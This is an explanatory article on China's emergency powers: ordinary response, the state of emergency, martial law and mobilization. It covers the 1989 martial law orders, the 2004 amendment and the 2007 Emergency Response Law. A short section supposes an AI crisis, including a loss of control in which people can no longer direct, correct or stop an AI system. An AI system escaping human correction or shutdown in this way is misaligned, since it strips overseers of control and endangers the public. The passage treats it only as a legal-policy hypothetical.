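# From emergency response to a declared state of emergency in Chinese law, and where an AI crisis would fall

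## The levels of emergency power in Chinese law

Chinese law deals with crises at two levels. Governments handle floods, explosions, epidemics and most unrest through ordinary emergency response, the measures that statutes and emergency plans already allow. The second level consists of a few exceptional regimes: a state of emergency (紧急状态), martial law (戒严), mobilization for national defense (动员) and a state of war. Each requires a formal decision by a particular top state body, and can give officials powers over people and property that they do not otherwise hold.

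The state of emergency entered the Constitution in 2004, but as of 2022 no one had declared one in the constitutional sense, according to *"State of Emergency" and Enforcement of China's "Zero-Covid" Policy* from NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature. Police and courts also use the phrase loosely for typhoon warnings, days of heavy smog and seasonal fire bans, without putting an exceptional regime into effect.

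### The organs of state and the Party

The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's legislature and, under Article 57 of the Constitution, the highest organ of state power. It has about 3,000 deputies and meets once a year for about two weeks. In *People's Republic of China*, a survey of the country's legal response to COVID-19, Wang and Chen (2021) judged the NPC hardly capable of exercising its constitutional powers on that schedule.

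The NPC Standing Committee exercises most of them instead. It is a permanent body that had 175 members in 2021 and usually meets every two months. It passes and interprets laws, oversees the central government and the military command, and can annul government regulations that conflict with the Constitution. Its members may not hold office in the executive or the courts. It is the most important body for emergencies in the constitutional text because it decides on mobilization and on any state of emergency that covers a whole province or more.

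The State Council, the central government under the premier, runs the response to the worst ordinary emergencies. It can also start some exceptional regimes in smaller areas on its own authority.

The president's part is to proclaim. Under Article 80 of the Constitution, which the National People's Congress (2018) last amended eight years ago, the president declares a state of emergency or a state of war and issues mobilization orders "pursuant to decisions" of the NPC and its Standing Committee. The office has no power of its own to open any of these regimes. (The current president, Xi Jinping, also heads the Communist Party and the military command, so the person is far more powerful than the office.)

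The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. Its chair answers to the NPC and the NPC Standing Committee. The commission joins the State Council in proposing mobilization, but the Constitution gives it no role in deciding on a state of emergency.

The Communist Party leads all of these bodies. Article 1 of the Constitution describes Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan (*全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划*) extends it to every stage of lawmaking. No state organ can supervise the Party. Wang and Chen found that Party authorities made or approved most decisions in the first months of COVID-19, although Chinese law had no provisions for Party decision-making in state affairs. The law therefore determines which body must adopt a decision for it to be valid, but the Party leadership would almost certainly make the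 political choice beforehand on a matter as grave as a state of emergency.

### Emergency incidents and ordinary response

Ordinary response begins with an emergency incident (突发事件). The governing statute is the Emergency Response Law of 2007. Its current text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), took effect on November 1, 2024. Under Article 2, an emergency incident is an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and calls for emergency measures. It must also belong to one of four categories:

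- Natural disasters (自然灾害) are events such as floods and earthquakes.
- Accident disasters (事故灾难) are industrial and technical failures, and the law puts special duties of prevention on mines, smelters, building firms and handlers of dangerous materials.
- Public health incidents (公共卫生事件) are chiefly epidemics, for which the separate law on infectious diseases takes precedence wherever it has a rule of its own.
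- Social safety incidents (社会安全事件) are clashes and disorder, to judge by the measures that the law provides for them, such as separating violent parties, sealing off roads and checking identity papers.

Natural disasters, accident disasters and public health incidents also carry one of four grades of severity, which depend on the social harm, the area affected and similar factors. The State Council, or a department that it chooses, sets the thresholds. What the grades mean in practice is easiest to see from the duties that come with them:

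- A common incident (一般) is the lowest grade and would usually stay with the county government, which has first responsibility for any incident on its territory.
- At the relatively serious grade (较大), organizations start to face fines if their neglect of prevention led to the incident.
- A local government that expects a serious incident (重大) must report upward at once and alert the local garrison and any neighboring areas at risk.
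- An especially serious incident (特别重大) goes to the State Council, which decides on the response under the premier's leadership.

The grading rule in Article 3 leaves out social safety incidents. This is slightly awkward because the law's test for a state of emergency first requires an "especially serious" incident and does not exclude social safety incidents.

Severity is a property of the event. The response level is a separate scale, and it measures how strongly the authorities react. Under Article 71 it runs from Level IV up to Level I, and governments fix the levels in their emergency plans according to the nature of the event, the harm it may do and how far it may reach. Because possible harm counts, a government can start a high-level response before anyone knows how severe the event will turn out to be. (Warnings issued before an event have yet another scale, with colors from blue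 up to red.)

Even Level I is part of ordinary emergency response. Wang and Chen recount that by January 30, 2020, 31 provinces and autonomous regions had invoked Level I against COVID-19, but no one had declared a state of emergency. Legally, the Constitution and the statutes that protect basic rights stayed in normal operation throughout.

At this level, officials responding to a natural disaster, accident or disease outbreak may seal off areas, restrict movement, ban the use of equipment and halt business activity that could make the harm worse. After a social safety incident, they may control buildings, equipment and the supply of fuel, electricity and water in a given area. In either case, they may requisition private property, with compensation. The main legal limit is Article 10, which requires measures to be proportionate to the harm. Officials who have several options must choose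 the one that best protects people's rights.

### The exceptional regimes

The Constitution specifies who may impose a state of emergency and over what territory, but not when one is justified. That test is in Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law, which in brief requires an especially serious incident that ordinary measures cannot bring under control. During a state of emergency, the authorities may take extraordinary measures (非常措施) under existing laws or under special rules that the Standing Committee makes for the occasion.

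Martial law applies to a narrower set of situations. Under the NPC Standing Committee's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (1996), it is for turmoil, riot or serious disturbance that gravely endangers national unity, security or public safety, where only extraordinary measures can keep order and protect lives and property. While it lasts, the state may make special rules on how citizens exercise their constitutional rights in the area. The Constitution has not mentioned martial law since 2004, but a bilingual copy of the NPC Standing Committee's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China* (1996), posted in 2021, still lists the statute as effective. The line between martial law and a state of emergency is not clear-cut, because the 1996 statute describes the kind of disorder that justifies martial law as a 紧急状态, the term the Constitution now uses for a state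 of emergency.

Mobilization puts people, industry and property at the service of national defense. Under Article 47 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the state mobilizes when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests come under threat. The Standing Committee adopted a revision of the more detailed mobilization statute in August 2026, and it took effect on October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The April 2026 draft, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), gives the clearest account of the procedure. Under the draft, the State Council and the Central Military Commission propose mobilization, the Standing Committee decides and the president issues the order. The adopted law has 82 articles and the draft had 80, so the article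 numbers in the table below, which come from the draft, may have changed.

A state of war is the only regime in which the full NPC has a direct role. The Standing Committee can decide on it only when the NPC is not in session, and only in response to armed aggression against China or to honor a common defense treaty.

The table shows the regimes as of December 2026. "Province" includes autonomous regions and the cities directly under the central government, such as Beijing and Shanghai.

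| Regime | Who decides | Territory | Trigger | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emergency response | County government first, then higher governments; State Council for especially serious incidents | Wherever the incident occurs | An emergency incident | Emergency Response Law, Arts. 2, 17–19, 71–76 |
| State of emergency | NPC Standing Committee (the president declares it), or State Council | Standing Committee: the country or a whole province. State Council: part of a province | An especially serious incident that ordinary measures cannot control | Constitution, Arts. 67(21), 80, 89(16); Emergency Response Law, Art. 103 |
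| Martial law | NPC Standing Committee at the State Council's request (the president issues the order), or State Council (the premier issues the order) | Same division as for a state of emergency | Turmoil, riot or serious disturbance that only extraordinary measures can contain | Martial Law, Arts. 2–3 |
| Partial mobilization | NPC Standing Committee (the president issues the order) | Part of the country | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests | Constitution, Arts. 67(20), 80; National Defense Law, Art. 47; revised mobilization law (draft Arts. 12–13) |
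| General mobilization | Same as for partial mobilization | The whole country | Same as for partial mobilization, with no higher threshold | Same as for partial mobilization |
| State of war | NPC, or its Standing Committee between sessions (the president declares it) | The country | For the Standing Committee: armed aggression or a treaty duty of common defense. For the NPC: none stated | Constitution, Arts. 62(15), 67(19), 80 |

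Some of these references are one number higher than in older works. The 2018 amendment added an item on the new supervision commission to the Standing Committee's list of powers, which moved the state of emergency from Article 67(20) to Article 67(21).

In January 2020 the authorities locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in Hubei province, and soon afterwards the whole province. If they had wanted a constitutional state of emergency, the State Council could have declared one for Wuhan, because the city is only part of Hubei. A declaration covering all of Hubei would have needed the Standing Committee. Severity does not affect which body has the power, so the State Council can declare a state of emergency for a catastrophe inside one city but not for a milder crisis across a whole province. The State Council must also use its power "in accordance with the law", a condition that Article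 67 does not attach to the Standing Committee's power.

The levels in the table need not be used in order. Neither the Constitution nor the mobilization draft makes a state of emergency a condition for mobilization, so the Standing Committee could order mobilization while every local government was still in ordinary response. Mobilization can also be used outside war. *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, described it as a response to "war and non-war emergencies". China Daily reported that one stated aim of the 2026 revision was to connect mobilization with emergency response.

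Mobilization may also be the quicker route. Under Article 13 of the draft, the State Council and the Central Military Commission could take necessary mobilization measures immediately if they faced a direct threat, and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law has no comparable provision for entering a state of emergency.

### Where an AI crisis would start

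A crisis caused by artificial intelligence might be an AI-driven attack on the power grid, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Emergency Response Law has no category for either. It mentions AI only in Article 56, on the technologies that the state should use to handle emergencies. Officials would presumably have to classify the event by its effects, for instance as an accident disaster or a social safety incident, and begin with ordinary response, the first row of the table.

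The table suggests that an AI crisis could move from there to more than one other level of emergency power, though this is an inference from texts that were not written with AI in mind. Failure of ordinary measures would point toward a state of emergency, and large-scale disorder toward martial law. A threat to national security or development interests could justify mobilization whether or not ordinary measures had failed. Territorial limits could cause problems early on, because the State Council's own power does not extend to a whole province, and a system running in data centers across the country might not stay within any area that the State Council could cover alone.

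## Martial law before 2004

From 1982 to 2004, martial law was the only exceptional regime the Constitution provided for a domestic crisis. The Constitution also provided for mobilization and a state of war, but those were for national defense. Premier Li Peng declared martial law twice, both times in 1989, and the legislature did not pass a martial law statute until 1996.

### The 1982 wording

In the original 1982 text, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *Constitution Of The People's Republic Of China, 1982* (1982), Article 67(20) gave the NPC Standing Committee the power to impose martial law in the whole country or in whole provinces, and Article 89(16) gave the State Council that power in parts of provinces. The 2004 amendment changed only the term in these articles, from "martial law" to "state of emergency".

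The State Council's share of the power to declare martial law was new in the 1982 Constitution. Under Article 31 of the 1954 Constitution, the Standing Committee alone decided on martial law in all or part of the country. Under that rule, both 1989 declarations would have needed the Standing Committee's approval, which the 1982 text did not require for either.

The 1982 Constitution set no test for when martial law was justified, listed no powers, fixed no maximum length and did not define the army's role. Any legal limits in 1989 had to come from more general rules, such as those on how the State Council makes decisions.

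### Lhasa, March 1989

The first declaration followed three days of pro-independence protests and rioting in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet. State media initially reported 12 dead and more than 100 injured. Tibet Information Network's *A Struggle of Blood and Fire* (1999) estimated that 70 or more Tibetans were shot dead between March 5 and 7, though it said an exact count was impossible. It also called the order the first official martial law in the history of the People's Republic.

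Li signed the order in the name of the State Council, and it took effect at midnight between March 7 and 8. The official news agency said the order responded to repeated separatist disturbances that had severely disrupted social stability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Orders Martial Law, Deploys Troops in Tibet*. The State Council could act without the Standing Committee because Lhasa is only part of the Tibet Autonomous Region.

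The local authorities then set up checkpoints for traffic into the city and banned all gatherings. Police told foreign tourists to leave by noon on Thursday, less than two days after the order took effect. Human Rights Watch judged that expelling foreign observers largely removed Tibet from international scrutiny. Martial law in Lhasa lasted nearly 14 months, until May 1, 1990.

### Beijing, May 1989

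The second declaration targeted the student-led protests that had begun in April and had filled Tiananmen Square since a hunger strike started on May 13. Li signed this order too. The *Order from the State Council on the Imposition of Martial Law* cited Article 89(16) and imposed martial law on "parts of Beijing" from 10 a.m. on May 20. It left the city government to decide the measures, and the city issued three orders of its own the same day.

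The first municipal order named eight districts: Dongcheng, Xicheng, Chongwen, Xuanwu, Shijingshan, Haidian, Fengtai and Chaoyang. Together they made up the urban core of the capital, including the square and the seat of the central government. The order left out the outer districts and the rural counties. Beijing ranks as a province, so an order for the whole municipality would have had to go to the Standing Committee. Leaving out the outskirts cost the government little in practice, and it kept the decision inside the State Council. (Whether anyone drew the boundary for that reason is a matter of guesswork.)

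The restrictions covered strikes, demonstrations, public speeches and the work of reporters, according to *Information on military rule imposed on the media after 19 May 1989*. For the first few days they had almost no effect. Crowds blocked the army's trucks on the roads into the city, and Beijing Review (1989), a state-run weekly, reported that martial law had still not come into effect 96 hours after the declaration. Most of the residents its reporters interviewed thought martial law was unnecessary, saying that there had been no looting, arson or violence and that the police could manage. This objection had no legal force because the Constitution set no threshold for declaring martial law.

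On the night of June 3–4 the army forced its way to the square and killed at least hundreds of people. The Los Angeles Times' *No End in Sight to Martial Law in Beijing* reported that the State Council's spokesman, Yuan Mu, was asked in July when martial law would end. He promised a time limit but could not say what it was. Li lifted martial law effective midnight on January 10, 1990, after nearly eight months. Deseret News' *Chinese Lift Martial Law in Beijing* called the step largely cosmetic, since strict laws against dissent stayed in force. Human Rights Watch took the same view of the lifting of martial law in both cities, where a massive armed security force remained.

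### Was the Beijing order lawful?

An Zhiguo's editorial in Beijing Review, *On the Events in Beijing* (1989), gave the government's position that the State Council had acted in accordance with the Constitution. This seems right on the division of territory, because Article 89(16) let the State Council impose martial law in parts of a province-level city, and the order covered eight districts of Beijing.

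The serious objection concerns how the State Council reached the decision. Article 4 of its organic law required it to discuss major issues at an executive or plenary meeting. Critics argue that Li signed the Beijing order without holding either, whereas the State Council had met before the Lhasa order. Li announced tough measures to a large gathering of Party, government and military officials on the evening of May 19, but that would not have counted as either kind of meeting. An's editorial did not address the point. The Constitution gives the premier overall responsibility for the State Council's work, but this is a weak defense of the order because it does not remove a duty to hold a meeting first. If the critics have the facts right, the order had a proper constitutional basis but was issued through a defective procedure.

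According to the National Security Archive's *New Documents Reveal U.S. Perceptions*, documents smuggled out of the Party's archives describe a five-member Politburo Standing Committee that deadlocked over martial law, leaving Party elders led by Deng Xiaoping to decide. If the documents are genuine, the State Council gave legal form to a decision that people outside it had already made.

Sending in the army raised a separate question of authority, since troops answered to the Central Military Commission, not the premier. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into Beijing and was court-martialed. Video of the trial leaked in November 2025. China Digital Times' transcript, *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), says in an editors' note that Xu raised the procedural objection that, under the commission's rules at the time, a major order to move troops needed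 the signatures of both Deng, its chairman, and Zhao Ziyang, its first vice-chairman. Zhao, who was also the Party's general secretary, later lost his post on the commission for supporting the "turmoil".

### Could the legislature have reviewed it?

Article 67 formally gave the Standing Committee the power to supervise the State Council and to annul any of its decisions or orders that conflicted with the Constitution or a statute. The members had to meet before they could use this power, and several dozen of them tried to get a meeting called.

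The main account is a statement that Hu Jiwei, a Standing Committee member, wrote in his own defense, which a July issue of Beijing Review (1989) summarized. By his count, 24 members asked for an urgent session on May 17 and 12 more the next day, before the declaration. The magazine's report in May had mentioned only 12 members on May 17. On May 21, the day after martial law began, 38 people signed a new letter proposing a session from May 24 to 26 to find a legal way out of the crisis. Beijing's main news organizations did not publish it. Hu denied a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the appeal included removing Li as premier.

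Zhao also called for an emergency session. Some people put their hopes in Wan Li, the Standing Committee's chairman, who was abroad when martial law began. He flew back to Shanghai instead of Beijing, and Amnesty International UK recorded the uncertainty over whether he would go on to the capital and convene the committee. No session took place in May.

When the Standing Committee finally met, from June 29 to July 6, it heard a report from Beijing's mayor and passed a resolution expressing satisfaction with the State Council's measures. It removed Zhao from the military commission at Deng's request. Its leaders opened an investigation into the signature drive, which one official called part of a conspiracy. Hu still maintained that his actions were "totally proper and lawful".

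The Standing Committee's power of review therefore existed on paper but was useless when it mattered, because nothing required the committee to meet within a set number of days after the State Council declared martial law. A group of members could request a session but could not force one.

### Hong Kong's separate clause

The next text on emergency powers was the Basic Law, the mini-constitution that applies only to Hong Kong. The NPC adopted it in April 1990, while Lhasa was still under martial law, and it took effect when Britain handed over the territory in 1997. Article 18(4) lets the NPC Standing Committee decide that Hong Kong is in a state of emergency (紧急状态). The Basic Law used this term for a formal legal regime 14 years before the Constitution did.

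The clause requires turmoil within Hong Kong that endangers national unity or security and is beyond the control of the Hong Kong government. Once the Standing Committee has made its decision, the central government may order "the relevant national laws" to apply in the city. A declaration of a state of war has the same effect. ARTICLE 19 and the Hong Kong Journalists Association named martial law as one obvious candidate. They added that the Standing Committee can act without a request from Hong Kong, and that "turmoil" had no settled meaning in the city's law. On the mainland, the word was a familiar political label and the official term for the 1989 protests.

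Legal scholars Hualing Fu and Xiaobo Zhai argue that Article 18(4) leaves Hong Kong with two emergency regimes. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Two Paradigms of Emergency Power* summarizes their case. The Hong Kong government runs the internal regime under the rule of law, with significant legal and political constraints. The Standing Committee controls the external regime, which Fu and Zhai describe as a state of exception, in which an authoritarian state manages the crisis largely free of legal rules and democratic responsibility. They therefore advise Hong Kong to handle its emergencies itself, so that the Standing Committee never invokes the external regime.

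Eric Ip, another legal scholar, reads the clause more narrowly. According to the abstract in the University of Hong Kong Faculty of Law's *Eric Ip on Constitutional Limits on States of Emergency under Article 18(4)* (2020), the clause does not give the Standing Committee lawful authority to suspend the Basic Law or the relevant parts of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The two positions can be reconciled, because Ip is concerned with what the text permits, while Fu and Zhai are concerned with how the mainland authorities would probably behave once they had control. It is hard to see who would enforce Ip's limits, since the Standing Committee also has the final power to interpret the Basic Law.

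Beijing did not invoke the clause during the protests of 2019, although lawyers and commentators debated it widely that September. The national security law of June 2020 gave the central authorities another way to intervene. Shen Chunyao, who heads the Standing Committee's Basic Law Committee, said that one aim of the law was to prevent an Article 18(4) emergency from arising.

### The Martial Law of 1996

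A general statute on martial law came last. The Independent reported that by the time a draft reached the legislature, the government had twice used a power that no law described, and that foreign diplomats welcomed the attempt to spell it out in more detail. The Standing Committee adopted the law on March 1, 1996. The following year, Amnesty International wrote that it "only adds to the existing legal tools of repression".

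Article 2 supplies the test that the Constitution lacked. Martial law may be imposed when turmoil, riot or serious disturbance (动乱、暴乱或者严重骚乱) is so grave that only extraordinary measures can contain it. The law calls such a situation a "state of emergency", and Article 12 requires the authorities to lift martial law promptly once the situation has ended. The Moscow Times' *China Readying Martial Law Plans* quoted one of the drafters using the phrase in the same way. In 1996 the phrase described a factual situation, and martial law was the legal response to it. It did not also become the name of a constitutional regime until 2004.

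The law divides the power to decide on martial law as the Constitution does, but it adds a step. When the decision belongs to the Standing Committee, the State Council must first submit the matter to it, so the law does not provide for the Standing Committee to act on its own initiative.

The law sets more specific rules on the use of force than any that existed in 1989. Under Article 8, the police and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, carry out martial law. The army may only assist, and only if the State Council proposes its use and the Central Military Commission approves. Troops work within the plans of a martial law command set up by civilian authorities but take orders from a military body that the commission designates.

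Most of the law is a catalogue of powers, which apply only in the area under martial law:

| Subject | What the authorities may do | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Ban or restrict gatherings, marches and street speeches; ban strikes by workers, traders and students; ban any activity against martial law | 13 |
| Press | Impose controls on news | 13 |
| Communications | Control communications, post and telecommunications | 13 |
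| Movement | Control entry to and exit from the country; close off traffic zones; check papers, vehicles and belongings | 13, 14, 22 |
| Curfew | Require identity papers and a special pass in public places; hold violators until the curfew ends in the morning | 15, 23 |
| Dangerous goods | Place special controls on weapons, certain knives, explosives, hazardous chemicals, radioactive materials and poisons | 16 |
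| Requisition | Temporarily take buildings, facilities, vehicles and machinery from state bodies, companies and individuals | 17 |
| Daily necessities | Control production, transport, supply and prices | 19 |

Governments at county level and above normally order requisitions. In a very urgent case, a police or army commander on the spot can order one directly. The owner must get a receipt, and afterwards must get either the property back or compensation for damage under state rules.

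Officers may also immediately detain anyone they strongly suspect of a crime against state security or public order, and anyone who obstructs them or defies a curfew. These detentions need not follow the time limits in the ordinary criminal procedure law, but a formal arrest still requires a decision or approval from the procuratorate, the state prosecution service. Officers may use firearms when police equipment cannot stop certain dangers, such as violence that threatens someone's life or an attack on a guarded site.

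The order must state the area, the starting time and the body in charge, but it need not give an end date. The authorities must publish any measure that the public has to obey, and officers who abuse their powers face legal liability. However, the law does not exempt any constitutional right from the special rules that the state may make under Article 4.

It also does not fix the weakness that 1989 exposed. The Standing Committee has no duty to review a declaration by the State Council, and the courts do not hear challenges. A 2000 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court classed imposing martial law as an act of state, which citizens cannot contest in an administrative suit. It did the same for general mobilization and for declaring a state of emergency, even though the Constitution did not yet provide for one. In *論特別行政區基本法中的國家行為*, the legal scholar Wang Kai complained that the interpretation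 left unclear which bodies counted as authorized to take these steps.

Article 31 allows a milder response, without a declaration of martial law, to a sudden, serious riot in part of a single county or city. With the State Council's approval, a provincial government can seal off the scene, search and disperse rioters and detain organizers. If the police cannot cope, the Central Military Commission can send troops, so a troop deployment does not prove that martial law has been declared.

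The 1996 law still matters mainly because it is the fullest statement in Chinese law of what officials may do under an exceptional regime. The Emergency Response Law permits extraordinary measures during a state of emergency but does not list them. Officials could not apply the 1996 list in a state of emergency, because the statute grants its powers "during the period of martial law". They could use it as a model if the Standing Committee had to write special rules quickly.

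The martial law statute would be a poor model for a technological crisis, whether or not disorder caused by AI could trigger martial law. Its drafters had crowds, strikers and armed rioters in mind, and nearly every power in it applies to people or things they might carry. The closest matches are the powers to control telecommunications and requisition facilities, which could plausibly extend to a network or a data center. The statute has no express power to make a company shut down a computer system, preserve its records or lend the engineers who understand it.

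## The 2004 amendment and the emergency law that followed, 2003 to 2007

In the spring of 2003 China faced an epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a national crisis that did not fit martial law, which was meant for riots and serious disorder. In March 2004 the National People's Congress (NPC) replaced martial law in the Constitution with a broader regime, the state of emergency. Officials and scholars were already drafting a statute on how the new regime would work, but by the time it passed in 2007 they had turned it into a law on ordinary emergency response.

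### What SARS exposed

The government fought SARS under ordinary law, some of which it had to write during the outbreak. In May 2003 the State Council issued regulations on public health emergencies, which, among other things, let emergency command headquarters control food and water supplies. In *紧急状态与行政法治* (2004), an article on emergency power and the rule of law, Jiang Bixin, then a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, criticized China for rushing out some of its emergency legislation at the last minute.

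In China Daily's *Comment* (2004), Peng Zongchao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said that separate offices handled separate kinds of emergency, often communicated poorly, and had no body above them that could control the whole situation. The response to SARS improved once a high-level committee took command. Yu An, a law professor at Tsinghua, worried that some localities had relied on quarantine so heavily that they came close to violating individual rights.

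Martial law would not have solved either problem. Xinhua's *Constitutional amendment paves way for Emergency Law* (2004) quoted two professors at the China University of Political Science and Law on how martial law differs from an emergency law. Li Shuguang said an emergency law, unlike martial law, would also cover natural disasters, public health and economic crises. Cai Dingjian said martial law usually involves military measures, while an emergency law would normally need only administrative ones.

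Li believed that SARS had prompted the change of wording in the Constitution, but the idea was older. An official on the Standing Committee's legislative staff told Xinhua that when legislators discussed a martial law statute in 1990, someone suggested calling it an emergency law instead. They kept the original name because the Constitution provided only for martial law. SARS seems to have created the political opportunity for the change.

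### The amendment of March 2004

Formally, only the NPC Standing Committee or a fifth of the NPC's deputies can propose a constitutional amendment, and two-thirds of all deputies must approve it. Xu Anbiao (2004) explained in *宪法修改的程序与主要内容* that, in practice, the Communist Party's Central Committee had always made the initial proposal. It did so again in October 2003, and the Standing Committee sent the package to the NPC in December. According to *Constitutional Amendments Approved by the National People's Congress in March 2004*, the deputies deleted only one word from the preamble and several commas from the clauses on property. They therefore passed the new wording on emergencies exactly as the Party had proposed it.

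The vote took place on March 14, 2004. China Daily's *Details of the amendments to the Constitution* (2004) reported 2,863 votes in favor, 10 against and 17 abstentions. The package's clauses on private property and human rights drew far more attention than those on the state of emergency.

The amendment replaced "martial law" with "state of emergency" in Article 67 (the Standing Committee's powers), Article 80 (the president's duty to proclaim) and Article 89 (the State Council's powers). English-language state media at the time often translated the old term as "state of siege". The division of territory between the Standing Committee and the State Council stayed the same.

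Wang Zhaoguo, a vice-chair of the Standing Committee, presented the draft to the deputies on March 8, according to Xinhua's *Constitution amendments explained* (2004). The official explanation was that a state of emergency includes martial law but is not limited to it, so the new term would let the state respond to emergencies of every kind and would also match common international practice.

This explains why the legislature could delete martial law from the Constitution without repealing the 1996 statute. If martial law is one form of a state of emergency, the power to declare a state of emergency should include the power to declare martial law. But the legislature did not amend the statute to make that connection, so the constitutional basis for a future martial law order depends on reading the two texts together as Wang suggested.

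The amendment's wording does not tie a state of emergency to a particular cause. China Daily's *Amendment paves way for emergency bill* (2004) reported that the Constitution would now provide a basis for dealing with natural catastrophes, public health crises "and even economic crises". The wording could therefore in principle cover a crisis caused by AI, although no one appears to have raised that possibility in 2004.

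Along with the new term, the amendment added a short condition to Article 89. Meng (2004) reported in *State of emergency law to set basic rights* that the amended article lets the State Council act "in accordance with the provisions of law". The 1982 version had given it the power over martial law without that condition. Meeting the condition requires a law to follow, but in March 2004 no national statute defined a state of emergency or set out how to enter one.

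### The draft State of Emergency Law

Work on such a statute had started before the amendment. According to a local government's publicity outline, *《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》宣传要点*, the State Council formed its drafting group in May 2003, during the outbreak. The bill was one of 76 on the NPC's five-year legislative plan, and in February 2004 the Standing Committee added it to that year's plan.

The State Council's Legislative Affairs Office, which prepared the government's bills, delegated the drafting to a group of Tsinghua professors whose leaders included Yu An. Yu told China Daily that the law would limit state power and guarantee citizens a minimum of rights. Separate statutes already contained measures for floods, earthquakes and infectious diseases. The new law would deal with what all emergencies have in common.

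The planned law would define a state of emergency and set out the duties of government, business and individuals, the rules for releasing information, the limits on transport and communications, and how the courts would work during an emergency. At a seminar in April 2004, scholars discussed how to improve the draft. Liu Hainian of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted hearings before any declaration, to prevent needless losses and excessive restrictions on rights. It is hard to see how hearings could work in a fast-moving crisis, but the proposal shows that the participants thought declaring an emergency needed a procedure.

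The Tsinghua group expected to submit its draft that month, and the Standing Committee planned a first review in December 2004. But it did not receive a bill until June 2006, and by then the bill had a different name and purpose. The original draft has never been made public, as NPC Observer noted, so outsiders cannot check how Yu's ceiling and floor would have worked.

### Why the drafters changed course

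A background note that Hainan University posted on its website gives the fullest account of the change. After research and wide consultation, it says, those involved generally agreed that China needed an emergency response law first. The name became final in 2005. The note lists three main reasons:

- China urgently needed a general law to fix the widespread problems in its handling of emergency incidents.
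- A state of emergency statute was not urgent. A state of emergency is a special measure for the most serious incidents and would rarely be used, and if one became necessary, the authorities could decide on it under the Constitution, the Martial Law and other statutes.
- Rules on prevention and early response would help to keep ordinary incidents from growing into ones that required a state of emergency.

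The scale of everyday emergencies strengthened the first reason. CECC's *NPCSC To Examine a Draft Emergency Response Law in June* (2006), from the US congressional commission that monitors human rights in China, cited 5.6 million emergency incidents in 2004, with 210,000 deaths. It was often unclear who was responsible for dealing with them, and according to the Hainan note, some agencies were short of legal powers and awareness of risk.

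According to CECC, Yu gave another reason for the new name: it moved the focus to "local emergencies" and away from "extreme situations" that would require extreme limits on citizens' rights. This was a retreat from the original plan to specify in advance how far those limits could go.

Officials still had that plan in mind in February 2006, when Wang Yongqing, a deputy head of the Legislative Affairs Office, argued in the People's Daily for basic limits on what the state could do to citizens in a state of emergency. The state should not illegally take life, or restrict the right to a fair trial, equality before the law or freedom of religious belief. It should also pay compensation for property it took and give people a way to seek relief when officials infringed their rights. Wang's office was responsible for the bill, but the law passed the following year contains no such list.

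Cao Kangtai, head of the same office, presented the bill to the Standing Committee on June 24, 2006. Cao said it mainly regulated how the government prepares for hazards, detects and declares emergencies, handles them and recovers from the damage, according to Xinhua's *China mulls emergency management law* (2006). The drafters had studied about a dozen other countries, including the United States, Russia, Germany and Japan. A week earlier, Xinhua's *Draft law on handling emergencies deliberated* (2006) had quoted an NPC source who said the law would focus on preventing disasters and accidents.

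One public dispute was over the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $12,500, for news organizations that reported on emergencies without authorization. Wang Yongqing defended the draft in *Law 'will ensure accurate info'* (Sun, 2006), saying its aim was timely and accurate information, which local governments would have to provide. The final law has no such fine, but it punishes people who make up false information about an emergency or knowingly spread it.

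The Standing Committee considered the bill at three sessions and adopted it on August 30, 2007, as the Emergency Response Law. It is unclear how much of the original draft survived, though an authoritative account cited by NPC Observer suggests that most of the provisions did. Some scholars also claim that the "states of emergency" in the first draft became the graded levels of response in the final law. If they are right, the drafters moved most of their subject out of the exceptional regime and into ordinary government, which would help explain why so little was left to say about the state of emergency itself.

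### Article 69

A single article remained, in the law's supplementary provisions. The first of the two paragraphs in Article 69 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2007) covers entering a state of emergency. It requires an especially serious incident that gravely threatens lives, property, national security, public safety, the environment or social order. The measures in this law and other legislation must also be unable to eliminate, control or reduce the harm. If a state of emergency is then necessary, the Standing Committee or the State Council decides, within the limits and under the procedures in the Constitution and "relevant laws".

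The second paragraph deals with powers. Officials carry out extraordinary measures under the relevant laws, or the Standing Committee makes separate rules for them.

The first paragraph gave the mainland its first statutory test for a state of emergency. It also made the state of emergency a last resort, because even a terrible event does not qualify if ordinary measures can still reduce the harm.

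The rest of the article mostly refers to the Constitution and other laws. On procedure, the Constitution names the bodies that decide but hardly describes how they should do so, and the closest of the other laws, the Martial Law, has procedures only for martial law. There is a similar gap in the powers, because the statutes on floods, earthquakes and disease mainly provide measures for ordinary response, and the long list in the Martial Law applies only while martial law is in force. For most kinds of crisis, the Standing Committee would have to write the extraordinary measures itself after the crisis had begun.

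Article 69 is best read as linking ordinary emergency response to a separate statute that the drafters had decided not to write. They may have expected someone to write it later, but the 2007 law sets no deadline and assigns the task to no one.

### What the law left out

The table shows this gap by comparing the state of emergency with the two regimes that had their own statutes when the Emergency Response Law took effect on November 1, 2007.

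| Question | Ordinary emergency response | Martial law | State of emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ask for it? | No request needed | The State Council, if the Standing Committee is to decide | No rule |
| What powers follow? | Listed in the 2007 law, Arts. 49–52 | Listed in the Martial Law | No list; other laws or special rules apply |
| Is there a maximum length? | No | No | No |
| When must it end? | Officials must stop the measures once they have controlled or eliminated the threat (Art. 58) | Promptly after the disorder ends | No rule |
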